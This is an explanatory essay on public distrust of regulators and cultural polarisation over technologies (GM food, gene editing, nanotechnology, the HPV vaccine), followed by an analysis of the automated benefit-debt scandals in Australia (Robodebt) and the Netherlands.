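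Most of these questions are about institutions. Participants readily admitted that they knew little about genetics, and those with scientific training understood the technique no better. But they had firm views about how regulators behave, citing BSE, pesticides, contaminated Coca-Cola and water pollution from pig farms in Brittany. They concluded that officials call products safe without admitting what they don't know, act only when a scandal forces them to, and fail to enforce their own rules. Participants saw BSE as typical of how regulators behave, whereas many officials and companies believed it was the event that had destroyed the public's trust.

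They were more willing to accept GM medicines than GM food, partly because a medicine can save a life. They also thought medicines were tested more strictly, came with honest warnings about side effects and were monitored after they went on sale. The same technology seemed more acceptable to them when they trusted the institutions around it.

PABE cannot show how common these views were because its samples were not representative. All the Spanish groups came from Catalonia, and all the German ones from Baden-Württemberg. The researchers had also listed past untrustworthy behaviour, with BSE as an example, among the possible influences in their original proposal, and all five national teams analysed the discussions with a shared framework. They thought this had probably not made the results look alike, but said that other researchers would need to check. People also remember scandals better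 than successes, such as a regulator quietly keeping a dangerous additive off the market.

### Distrust learned from past failures

BSE is relevant to how far people should trust an official who tells them that a food is safe, even though it has no scientific connection to GM food. Officials sometimes complained that people were confusing the two.

Suppose Marie, a French shopper, thinks there is a 20% chance that a new GM food is harmful and a 30% chance that the regulator is careless. A careful regulator would call a harmful food safe 10% of the time, and a careless regulator would do so 95% of the time. Either would call a harmless food safe 95% of the time.

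| | Before a scandal | After a scandal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the regulator is careless | 30% | 68% |
| Chance that the food is harmful, before the regulator calls it safe | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the food is harmful, after the regulator calls it safe | 9% | 15% |

In the second column, a scandal like BSE is assumed to be five times as likely under a careless regulator as under a careful one. Marie learned nothing about soya from the scandal, so her initial estimate of the danger stays at 20%, but she now has less reason to trust the regulator's reassurance.

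This kind of distrust is an alternative explanation to identity-protective reasoning, and the two lead to different predictions. If Marie is judging the regulator by its record, she should also doubt its reassurances about foods she likes, and her trust should slowly recover if the regulator behaves well. She should also listen to scientists who had no part in the BSE affair. If she is instead trying to fit in with friends who oppose GM food, she will probably doubt the regulator when it approves a GM crop and cite it as an authority when it bans one.

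PABE's findings fit learned distrust better than identity-protective reasoning in one respect. Its participants came from very different parts of society but argued alike, while identity-protective reasoning should have made them argue differently wherever their social groups had taken different sides. But PABE did not measure anyone's loyalties or test how participants reacted to regulators who told them what they wanted to hear. Participants may also have argued alike because they shared an identity as ordinary people facing distant authorities.

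Learned distrust also explains the doubts of 1999 better than it explains certainty today. People who distrusted European regulators in 1999 had some reason to reserve judgement. Since then, scientific bodies in many countries have examined the food, and hundreds of millions of people have eaten it. If that has not changed someone's estimate of the danger at all, the regulators' handling of BSE is not enough to explain why.

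### Moral objections and overconfidence

Some psychologists doubt that opponents of GM food are weighing evidence. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. They found that 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of these opponents, or 45% of the whole sample, wanted it prohibited whatever the benefits and risks. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than the other respondents, both in general and by the thought of eating GM food.

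PABE's participants had seemed much more open to persuasion, perhaps because they talked for two hours or more and did not have to choose from a list of statements. Scott and colleagues also asked people to imagine that the risks are small. Someone who has often been promised that may not believe it, and may tick "prohibit" because they still have the risks in mind.

Edward Royzman and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020). They argued that most opponents consider GM food unsafe and of doubtful value, which is an ordinary judgement about consequences. They also criticised how Scott and colleagues had measured disgust, and presented new data that they said did not support widespread absolutism. The 45% is therefore best read as an upper limit. Even people who object absolutely may not be protecting an identity, since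 they can sincerely think something is wrong whatever their friends think.

For a 2019 paper, *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked 501 American adults to rate their understanding of GM food and then answer true-or-false questions about science and genetics. People with more extreme opposition to GM food rated their understanding higher but scored lower. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. They suggested that opinions about climate change may depend more on which group people belong to than on what they know.

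Later studies support part of this result. In a British survey, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found that strong supporters and strong opponents of genetics were both unusually confident, but only the strongest supporters had good reason to be. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* reports that 21% of the most confident participants were extremely negative about genetic modification, compared with 10–14% of the others. Confidence is still a poor way to identify extreme opponents, since most of the highly confident participants were not extremely negative.

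Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers' knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that people who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk in GM food, but tended to have more education and higher incomes. They had also encountered more negative information about it, which may have taught them many arguments without teaching them much genetics.

These results count most against opponents who say that GM food is unsafe. Many people misunderstand the biology. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* cites one survey in which only 57% of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and another in which 20% of Europeans thought that eating GM food could change their own genes. But Fernbach and colleagues' questions did not cover patents or the seed market, so a farmer who scored badly on them could still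 understand Monsanto's contract very well.

### Opposition without a party divide

In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats in the US said GM food was worse for people's health than other food. By 2019, 51% of all adults said so. Kahan's surveys also found little difference between left and right, and people who understood science better worried less about GM food whatever their politics. With climate change, the relationship between understanding science and worrying depended on people's politics.

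Opposition can be widespread without being polarised. If the share of people who distrust GM food rose from 40% to 80% in both parties, distrust would double, but there would still be no gap between the parties.

The wider the gap between parties on a question, the more a person's opinion also indicates which party they support. In a country with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, someone who thinks GM food is worse for health would have a 51% chance of being a Democrat, based on Pew's 2016 figures. Someone who would put renewable energy ahead of fossil fuels would have a 75% chance, based on its 2026 figures. Republicans who refuse a GM tomato give others in their party no reason to doubt their loyalty, so party identity gives them little motive to misread the evidence.

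A new technology and an unpopular company were evidently not enough to divide the American parties over genetically modified food. Cultural cognition would seem to predict a division, because people who favour equality and distrust business had an obvious company to blame in Monsanto. Party leaders also gave their voters no clear cue. In 2016, members of both parties in Congress voted for a national labelling law, and President Obama signed it.

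In one survey, more than half of American adults said they knew very little or nothing about GM food. In a 2015 Oklahoma State University survey, about 80% supported mandatory labels on food that contains DNA, which includes nearly all food. Some of the opposition to GM food in polls is probably a quick reaction to an unfamiliar phrase.

The lack of a party divide does not rule out other group loyalties, which a poll that sorts people only by party would miss. Organic farmers, environmental campaigners and biotechnologists could all lose friends or colleagues by changing their minds about GM crops. In France, the farmers' union Confédération Paysanne made opposition to GM crops part of a wider campaign against globalisation.

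### Gene editing and the old camps

Newer techniques let breeders change a plant's own genes at chosen points, often without adding anything from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the existing GM rules covered such plants. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a new law on these plants without amendments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). The Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments had argued that the proposal intruded on decisions that belong to member states.

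The law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional after an official check. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains that Parliament insisted on keeping plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides out of the lenient category. These were the main traits of the first GM crops. The European Commission says that the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules.

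Many of the old opponents also oppose the new law. Slovakia and a group that includes the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat have sued to overturn it, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, from the campaign site GMWatch. GMWatch's *Review 606* quotes an Austrian seed savers' association that expects "a wave of patents" and 21 Italian organisations that object both to the loss of safety checks and labels and to corporate control. The law does provide for an expert group to study the effects of patents on these plants, as the grain trade association Gafta notes.

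Material interest explains some of the positions. The German seed company KWS welcomes the law in its *Genome editing*, but points out that the traits excluded from the lenient category bring farmers elsewhere "major productivity benefits". Organic growers have the opposite interest. The law bans gene-edited plants from organic production, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, so organic growers need to know which plants are gene-edited. taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* (2026) reports that the German plaintiffs object that the law partly removes the duties to test and label such plants.

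Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, made two of the old complaints when he announced the lawsuit. In Týden's *Fico* (2026), he says he worries about how modified food could affect people's health, and then that it is once again "only about business". His government had also sued the EU that spring over its plan to end imports of Russian gas, so a wider quarrel with the EU may be part of his motive.

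England has changed its own rules, and the dispute there has mostly been about labels. In June 2026, the High Court ruled that ministers had not properly assessed the effects of their changes (FarmingUK, *Gene-edited food labelling row returns after court ruling*, 2026). The case was due back in court in November to decide the remedy (Case, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, 2026).

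Most of the people now arguing about gene editing belong to organisations that already had a position on GM crops, and the wider public has barely joined in. In the EU's 2019 survey on food safety, only 21% of people had heard of genome editing and 4% counted it among their main concerns. Patrick Holden, one of the claimants in the English case, wrote that people in the street probably could not say what a "precision bred organism" (England's official term for a gene-edited plant or animal) is. He added that eight in ten British people want all GM food labelled.

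## Nanotechnology and the HPV vaccine: a forecast of division and its outcome

Researchers can usually explain a dispute over a technology after it happens, but predicting which technologies will divide people is harder. Cultural cognition, for example, gave little reason to expect that American Republicans and Democrats would feel much the same about GM food. Kahan and colleagues made a forecast about nanotechnology, which uses materials engineered on the scale of atoms and molecules, when few Americans had heard of it. In the same years, Americans did divide over a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, although they had accepted a hepatitis B vaccine with much less controversy.

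### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

In early polls, the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, so some researchers expected support to grow as more people learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, predicted that people would divide by cultural worldview instead. They tested this on 1,862 American adults in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new medical treatments, and one on possible risks, such as particles that might be harmful to inhale.

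Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a scale from 1 (the risks are much greater) to 4 (the benefits are much greater). These were the average answers.

| Worldview | Definition only | With both paragraphs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchy and individualism | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Equality and community | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

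The two paragraphs left the overall average almost unchanged but moved the opposed groups apart by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. Republicans and Democrats both started at 2.66 and ended at 2.74 and 2.62, a gap that could be due to chance.

*Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan's later survey of this research, reports a wider split from a statistical simulation. Without the information, about 61% of each group saw more benefit than risk. With it, the figures were 86% for people who favoured hierarchy and individualism and 23% for people who favoured equality and community. The simulation probably describes people with strong worldviews, while the averages in the table include many people near the middle.

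Kahan argues that these people had almost no prior beliefs about nanotechnology to defend. But they had beliefs about companies, regulators and new technologies in general, which could reasonably lead them to read the same inconclusive paragraph on risks differently. No political group had a well-known position on nanotechnology in 2006, so people could at most have been loyal to a more general attitude towards industry.

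The experiment weakened the case for expecting support for nanotechnology to grow as people learned more about it. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology saw more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to explain that. People who worry little about technology had probably been more likely to read about it.

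### What happened to opinion on nanotechnology

In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' press release *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, the researchers said Americans might divide over nanotechnology as they had over nuclear power and climate change. One of them, Donald Braman, said another outcome was possible but unlikely unless government, business and educators did more to engage the public. In *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, Kahan and Rejeski (2009) wrote that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM organisms, though they too said this was not inevitable.

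The National Science Board's *Public assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2018) shows what percentage of American adults held each view over the following decade.

| View of nanotechnology | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits greater | 40 | 39 | 37 | 50 |
| Harms greater | 9 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| About equal | 19 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
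| Don't know | 32 | 40 | 43 | 21 |

Between 2010 and 2016, many people formed an opinion about nanotechnology, and more of them decided in favour than against. In a separate survey in the summer of 2014, reported in *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (Rose, 2015), 36% of people saw more benefit than risk and 35% saw more risk than benefit. But 74% felt uninformed about it, and 59% said it was unimportant to them personally.

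Neither set of figures separates people by party or worldview, so there could be a division that they don't show. Some evidence suggests that any division isn't large. In 2016, among the quarter of people who scored highest on a science quiz, 72% thought the benefits outweighed the harms and 8% thought the opposite, so there was probably no large group of well-informed opponents. Researchers who followed a few dozen people for three years also saw little sign of polarisation.

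The researchers had warned that nanotechnology could divide the public as nuclear power and climate change had, but this does not seem to have happened. They had mostly described what would happen if nanotechnology became prominent, though, and it never did. That condition makes the forecast much less useful, because the hard part is knowing which technologies will become prominent.

### The HPV vaccine and the hepatitis B vaccine

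In June 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Gardasil, an HPV vaccine made by Merck. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) soon recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12, because it works only if they get it before exposure to the virus. Dozens of states considered requiring it for school, and nearly all declined.

In *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, Kahan and Landrum (2017) blame this fight largely on how Merck introduced the vaccine. Merck asked for fast-track approval, which is reserved for treatments of serious disease. Cervical cancer qualified, so the first approval covered only girls and women, and journalists soon wrote about a "promiscuity" vaccine. Merck then paid Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights, to campaign for making the vaccine a school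 requirement.

Merck also gave money to the campaigns of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered the vaccination of schoolgirls. Reporters found out about the money, and the legislature overturned the order before any girl was vaccinated under it. Virginia did require the vaccine, after Merck agreed to open a factory there.

*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) suggests that Merck's motive was to dominate the market before GlaxoSmithKline could sell a rival vaccine. Kahan argues that if Merck had waited about three years, regulators would have approved the vaccine for both sexes, and health officials could have added it to the lists of vaccines required for school without a vote. Most parents would then have first heard about it from a paediatrician instead of from partisan news. Kahan and Landrum think that by the time many parents asked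 their doctor, they were judging the doctor by whether the advice matched their own side's view.

In the 1990s, health officials in many states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their lists of vaccines required for school without a fight like the one over the HPV vaccine, even though hepatitis B can also spread through sex and cause cancer. But the two vaccines differed in other ways too.

| | Hepatitis B vaccine | HPV vaccine |
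| --- | --- | --- |
| How the virus spreads | Sex, blood, and from mother to baby | Mainly sex |
| Who was to get the vaccine | Boys and girls, increasingly as babies | Girls aged 11 or 12 |
| Time on sale before the CDC recommended it for all of them | About ten years | A few weeks |
| How states decided whether to require it | Mostly through health officials | Mostly through legislatures |

Merck's choices explain why the first HPV vaccine was for girls only and why legislatures voted on it so soon, but the virus would have spread mainly through sex, and girls would have needed the vaccine just before adolescence, whatever Merck did. By contrast, a parent could accept a hepatitis B shot for a baby without thinking about the child's future sex life. Parents also had good reason to be more cautious about a vaccine that had been on sale for only weeks. Some critics pointed out that Merck had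 made Vioxx, a painkiller it withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Like Europeans who distrusted regulators after BSE, these critics based their distrust on a past record.

Vaccination rates are a poor measure of how much the dispute over the HPV vaccine mattered. Kahan reports that about 90% of children had the hepatitis B vaccine, while 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series. But most states required only the hepatitis B vaccine of the two for school, and a school requirement itself raises vaccination rates.

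England began giving an HPV vaccine to girls of 12 and 13 in 2008, and about 80% of the first year group had all three doses. The vaccine was new and only for girls there too, so neither fact guarantees a national dispute. England did not make the vaccine compulsory, which supports Kahan's argument, but nurses also made it easy to accept by giving it free at school. Rhode Island came closer to Kahan's preferred route in 2015, when health officials required the vaccine for both boys and girls. Some parents protested, but the requirement stayed in place.

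Merck's campaign probably turned a sensitive subject into a partisan one. It is less clear that a slower introduction would have made the HPV vaccine as uncontroversial as the hepatitis B vaccine.

### Who makes the argument

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) tested whether people's view of the vaccine depends on who argues for it. They surveyed 1,538 American adults in April and August 2007. Of these, 254 read no arguments, and 252 read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against. The other 1,032 read the same two arguments, each beside a photograph of an invented professor and a list of his books.

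The researchers created four fictional professors, one for each combination of worldviews, and checked in advance that people could guess the professors' values. One had written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. All four were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the comparison. The researchers randomly chose which two professors each person saw and which side each professor took.

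The table shows how risky people thought the vaccine was, on a scale from 1 to 4, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

| What people read | Hierarchy and individualism | Equality and community | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without names | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Professors taking the expected sides | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Professors taking the opposite sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

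In the third row, a professor who shared the reader's values argued for the side the reader already leaned towards, and a professor with opposite values argued against it. When the professors swapped sides, most of the division disappeared. Surprise alone cannot explain this, because both professors were then taking unexpected positions and the effects should have cancelled out. Readers seem to have given more weight to the professor who shared their values.

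The last row is less certain than it looks. The model assumed that an advocate's closeness to the reader has the same effect at every distance. If swapping sides narrows the gap less than matching them widens it, the true gap would be larger than the model's estimate. The model also explained only 7% of the variation in people's answers. Merck ended its lobbying in February 2007, after the public fight had begun, so even people who read no arguments in the study may already have heard some.

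Worldview was related to concern about the vaccine in the opposite direction from concern about nanotechnology. People who favoured hierarchy and individualism were more worried about the vaccine than people who favoured equality and community. Kahan and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the first group to dislike both the apparent tolerance of teenage sex and the idea of compulsory vaccination. But the same worldviews could also have been used to predict that people suspicious of business would reject a product that Merck, a large drug company, stood to profit from and was lobbying to make compulsory. To predict who will object, the theory needs a separate judgement about what each technology will mean to people.

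Merck may have tried something like the swap in real life. Kahan and Landrum suggest the company might have hoped Perry would win over religious conservatives. He shared many of their values, but once they knew about the money, they had a reason to doubt his judgement of the vaccine.

### Other attempts to reduce the division

Kahan and Rejeski also report that describing nanotechnology's use in consumer goods made it look better to individualists and worse to people who favour equality and community, while describing its use in government pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. People were partly judging who would use the technology and for what. Kahan and colleagues then tried an example meant to please everyone, in which companies make money by cleaning up the environment, but it did not bring the groups together. Stressing that nanotechnology could reduce frightening dangers, such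 as arsenic in water, even made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier.

In a later experiment, described in Kahan (2015), *What is the “science of science communication”?*, people in the United States and Britain judged evidence of global warming after reading about possible responses to it. Those who read about cutting carbon emissions were more divided than a control group. The division faded among those who read about plans to study geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

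Kahan thinks geoengineering appealed to people who admire human ingenuity and made the evidence less threatening to their identity. Or they may just have disliked emission limits, and become less suspicious of the evidence once it no longer seemed to lead straight to those limits. That would still be motivated reasoning, but the motive would be dislike of a policy and not necessarily loyalty to a group.

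Self-affirmation is meant to make people feel secure enough to give up an opinion. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele asked people to write about a value that mattered to them, then showed them evidence against their view of the death penalty. The writing exercise made people more open to the evidence. Cohen later worked on the nanotechnology experiment, and he and his colleagues cited this research as a promising way to help people with different values learn the same facts.

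Later attempts to use self-affirmation in politics mostly failed. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Benjamin Lyons and colleagues, brought together experiments by several research teams. The teams used different self-affirmation exercises, which had little effect on factual beliefs, policy views, belief in conspiracies or dislike of the other party. Self-affirmation may still work in narrower circumstances, but it isn't a reliable way to settle a public dispute.

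### Why an experiment is a poor forecast

Kahan points out that the public is not divided over most risks, such as medical X-rays or artificial sweeteners. A division in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the public will divide. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new technologies eventually divide the public, and that people in experiments like the one on nanotechnology divide over all 5 of these and over 60 of the other 95. A technology that divided people in an experiment would then have only a 5 in 65 chance, about 8%, of dividing the public.

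The experiments show that a technology can divide people, but whether it does depends on events such as a lobbying campaign or a party leader's speech. These events can come long after the technology is introduced. In 2013, Kahan warned against grouping doubts about childhood vaccines with disbelief in climate change, because most parents of every political outlook still vaccinated their children. In a Cultural Cognition Project experiment, a message that made this connection led readers to begin to divide over the vaccines.

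COVID-19 then brought years of partisan argument about vaccines. Pew found that the share of Republicans who thought children should have to be vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella to attend public school fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while the share of Democrats stayed at about 85%. Even the hepatitis B vaccine became more political. In December 2025, federal vaccine advisers appointed by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., voted to stop recommending that every baby get it at birth.

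## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

In the 2010s, the Australian and Dutch governments each demanded large sums from people on benefits who often owed little or nothing. Automated systems played a part in both cases, and people disagreed over whether to blame the algorithms or the politicians, officials and laws behind them. Public inquiries later questioned the people involved and read government documents, so readers can check much of what each side said.

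### How Robodebt produced false debts

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered. If the average was higher than a person's reported earnings and the person didn't explain the difference, the government usually claimed that it had overpaid them.

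This method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Someone who earned $26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and went on benefits, would seem to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. In figures published by The Conversation, more than 80% of the recipients studied had periods when their income differed from their average by more than $200 a fortnight.

Deanna Amato earned $24,811 at a café in the year to June 2012 and became a full-time student partway through. She received $2,882 in student benefits that year, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) in her case. Her wages averaged about $954 a fortnight over the year, and the department that paid the benefits treated that average as her income for the months when she received them. It demanded about $2,900, roughly everything it had paid her, and took her $1,700 tax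 refund. After she sued, it cut the debt to $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm involving AI.

### What automation changed

Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's findings, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff used to select about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give more precise figures. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about fifty times the old rate.

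Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe the money. Some had to do this for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have expected the system to raise most debts by averaging. By late January 2017, it had raised debts this way for 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed.

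The software itself caused some errors, sometimes deleting income that people had declared or counting the same job twice. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission called the automation, "removing the human element", a key factor in the harm.

But staff had already used the averaging to raise debts by hand in 2015, so it did not depend on a computer. Even in Amato's case, a compliance officer made the decision. The department had written to an address she had left in 2014. The officer rang her twice, left messages, and applied the averaged figures less than an hour after the second call. A human check does little good if the person checking has been told to apply the same faulty rule.

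Robodebt automated simple arithmetic, but it is still often cited as a harm of AI. The AI Incident Database lists it, and Information Age, the magazine of Australia's computing society, treated it as a warning about AI in social services. The Star ran a Reuters story about it under the headline *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* (2022). The case is a fair warning about automated demands that nobody checks, but it is weak evidence that AI behaves in ways its makers don't intend, because Robodebt's income averaging did what its designers wanted.

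### What ministers and officials knew

In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

By early 2017, newspapers were publishing many stories about false debts. Ministers attacked the critics and maintained that the system had not changed. Officials misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, and the department ignored tribunal decisions that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In 2018, outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had them finish it. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General rejected it.

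Politicians mostly disagreed about which part of the government to blame. The Labor government that took office in 2022 blamed its predecessor, saying in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that "Liberal Ministers" had dismissed or ignored concerns for almost five years. Scott Morrison, the Liberal social services minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister, blamed officials for giving him bad advice.

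Morrison and other defenders also argued that income averaging was an old practice, which would mean that earlier governments had used it too. The Commission found that officials had averaged income before, but "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", as quoted in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Morrison had testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice and a "foundational way" of working. The Commission rejected this as untrue, according to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, a Labor minister's account.

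A second inquiry gave the defence more support. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found a "longstanding practice" of averaging income as a last resort, when an officer had searched thoroughly and still lacked enough information. Under Robodebt, officials didn't make that search before averaging the income of people who hadn't responded. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the inquiry's finding showed his evidence was "not untrue". But the inquiry had expressly left open whether anyone told him about the practice before the Cabinet decision.

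The long history of income averaging is a better defence of Morrison's honesty than of Robodebt. If earlier governments had also raised debts from averages without evidence of steady earnings, those debts would have been doubtful too. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that officials also used income apportionment where the law did not allow it, dividing earnings between neighbouring fortnights when it was unclear when a person had earned them. In *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*, the Ombudsman, Anderson, stressed that apportionment was different from Robodebt's averaging. Its use still suggests that officials misapplied the law beyond one automated scheme.

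### What the documents could settle

In 2021, a judge approved a settlement of about $112 million for the victims of Robodebt. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which had the power to demand evidence, later obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. As with the official revision of Chernobyl's cause, the new evidence changed what people could reasonably believe about who was responsible. The Commission's documents allowed the victims to claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

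In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a further $475 million in compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. By then the government accepted that it had lacked a proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. It had claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million, which it later refunded. Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and thought the case against the officials was stronger for the years after the problems became obvious in 2017. But the parties settled, so no court tried that case.

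About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

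Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had acted corruptly. One had misled officials in another department in 2015 about averaging, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both had retired. The Commission referred neither official to prosecutors because their admissions to it could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

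The anti-corruption inquiry cleared Morrison, although the Royal Commission had said he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. The two inquiries agreed about most of what happened but applied different standards. The Royal Commission asked whether Morrison had met a minister's responsibility to inform Cabinet properly, while the anti-corruption inquiry asked whether he had been dishonest. The anti-corruption inquiry noted that this was one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget, and thought a busy minister would naturally trust his departments' final advice.

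### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents childcare benefit in advance and can later reclaim it. During the 2010s, the office wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters, sometimes because they had sent a document late (DutchNews, 2023).

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications staff should check. The model learned from past cases, so the term AI fits it better than it fits Robodebt. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax office had also kept records of people's second nationality that it no longer needed, and had used nationality in searches for organised fraud. The authority found all these practices unlawful, and found the use of nationality in the model and the fraud searches discriminatory.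 The tax office admitted that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews (2020).

A bad risk score led to a check, but how much a family had to repay depended on how officials and judges read the benefits law. Suppose a parent had a childcare bill of €10,000, received €8,000 in benefit and could prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, the tax office could demand the whole €8,000 because proof of €200 was missing. According to a later parliamentary inquiry quoted in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, accepted this for years despite knowing the "disastrous consequences". It stopped doing so in 2019.

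Despite its title, Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, blamed the officials who had built discrimination into the model as well as the model itself. The Dutch House of Representatives' first inquiry, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

A second parliamentary inquiry, which looked further back, found in 2024 that MPs had voted for bad laws and that MPs and journalists had encouraged each other to demand tougher policies (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Some of the mistakes were 20 years old and predated the risk model. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation that year. One couple told reporters that they were still trying to get their children back from foster care (DutchNews, *Childcare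 benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

### Cause, duty and prevention

The three questions about cause have different answers in the two countries.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would the harm have happened without the automation? | Yes, but probably to far fewer people | Much of it, though partly to different families |
| Who broke a duty? | Officials who misled others, and a government that claimed debts without legal authority | The tax office, by discriminating; the inquiries also faulted ministers, parliament and judges |
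| What would best prevent a repeat? | Independent legal advice before Cabinet decides, and a search for real earnings before anyone claims a debt | Reclaiming only the part of a benefit that a family was not entitled to, and keeping nationality out of risk scores |

People who blamed institutions were largely right in both cases. Robodebt's computers would have sent out far fewer false debts without income averaging. A Dutch family that the model picked unfairly would still have suffered discrimination without the all-or-nothing approach, but a small mistake would not have ruined the family.

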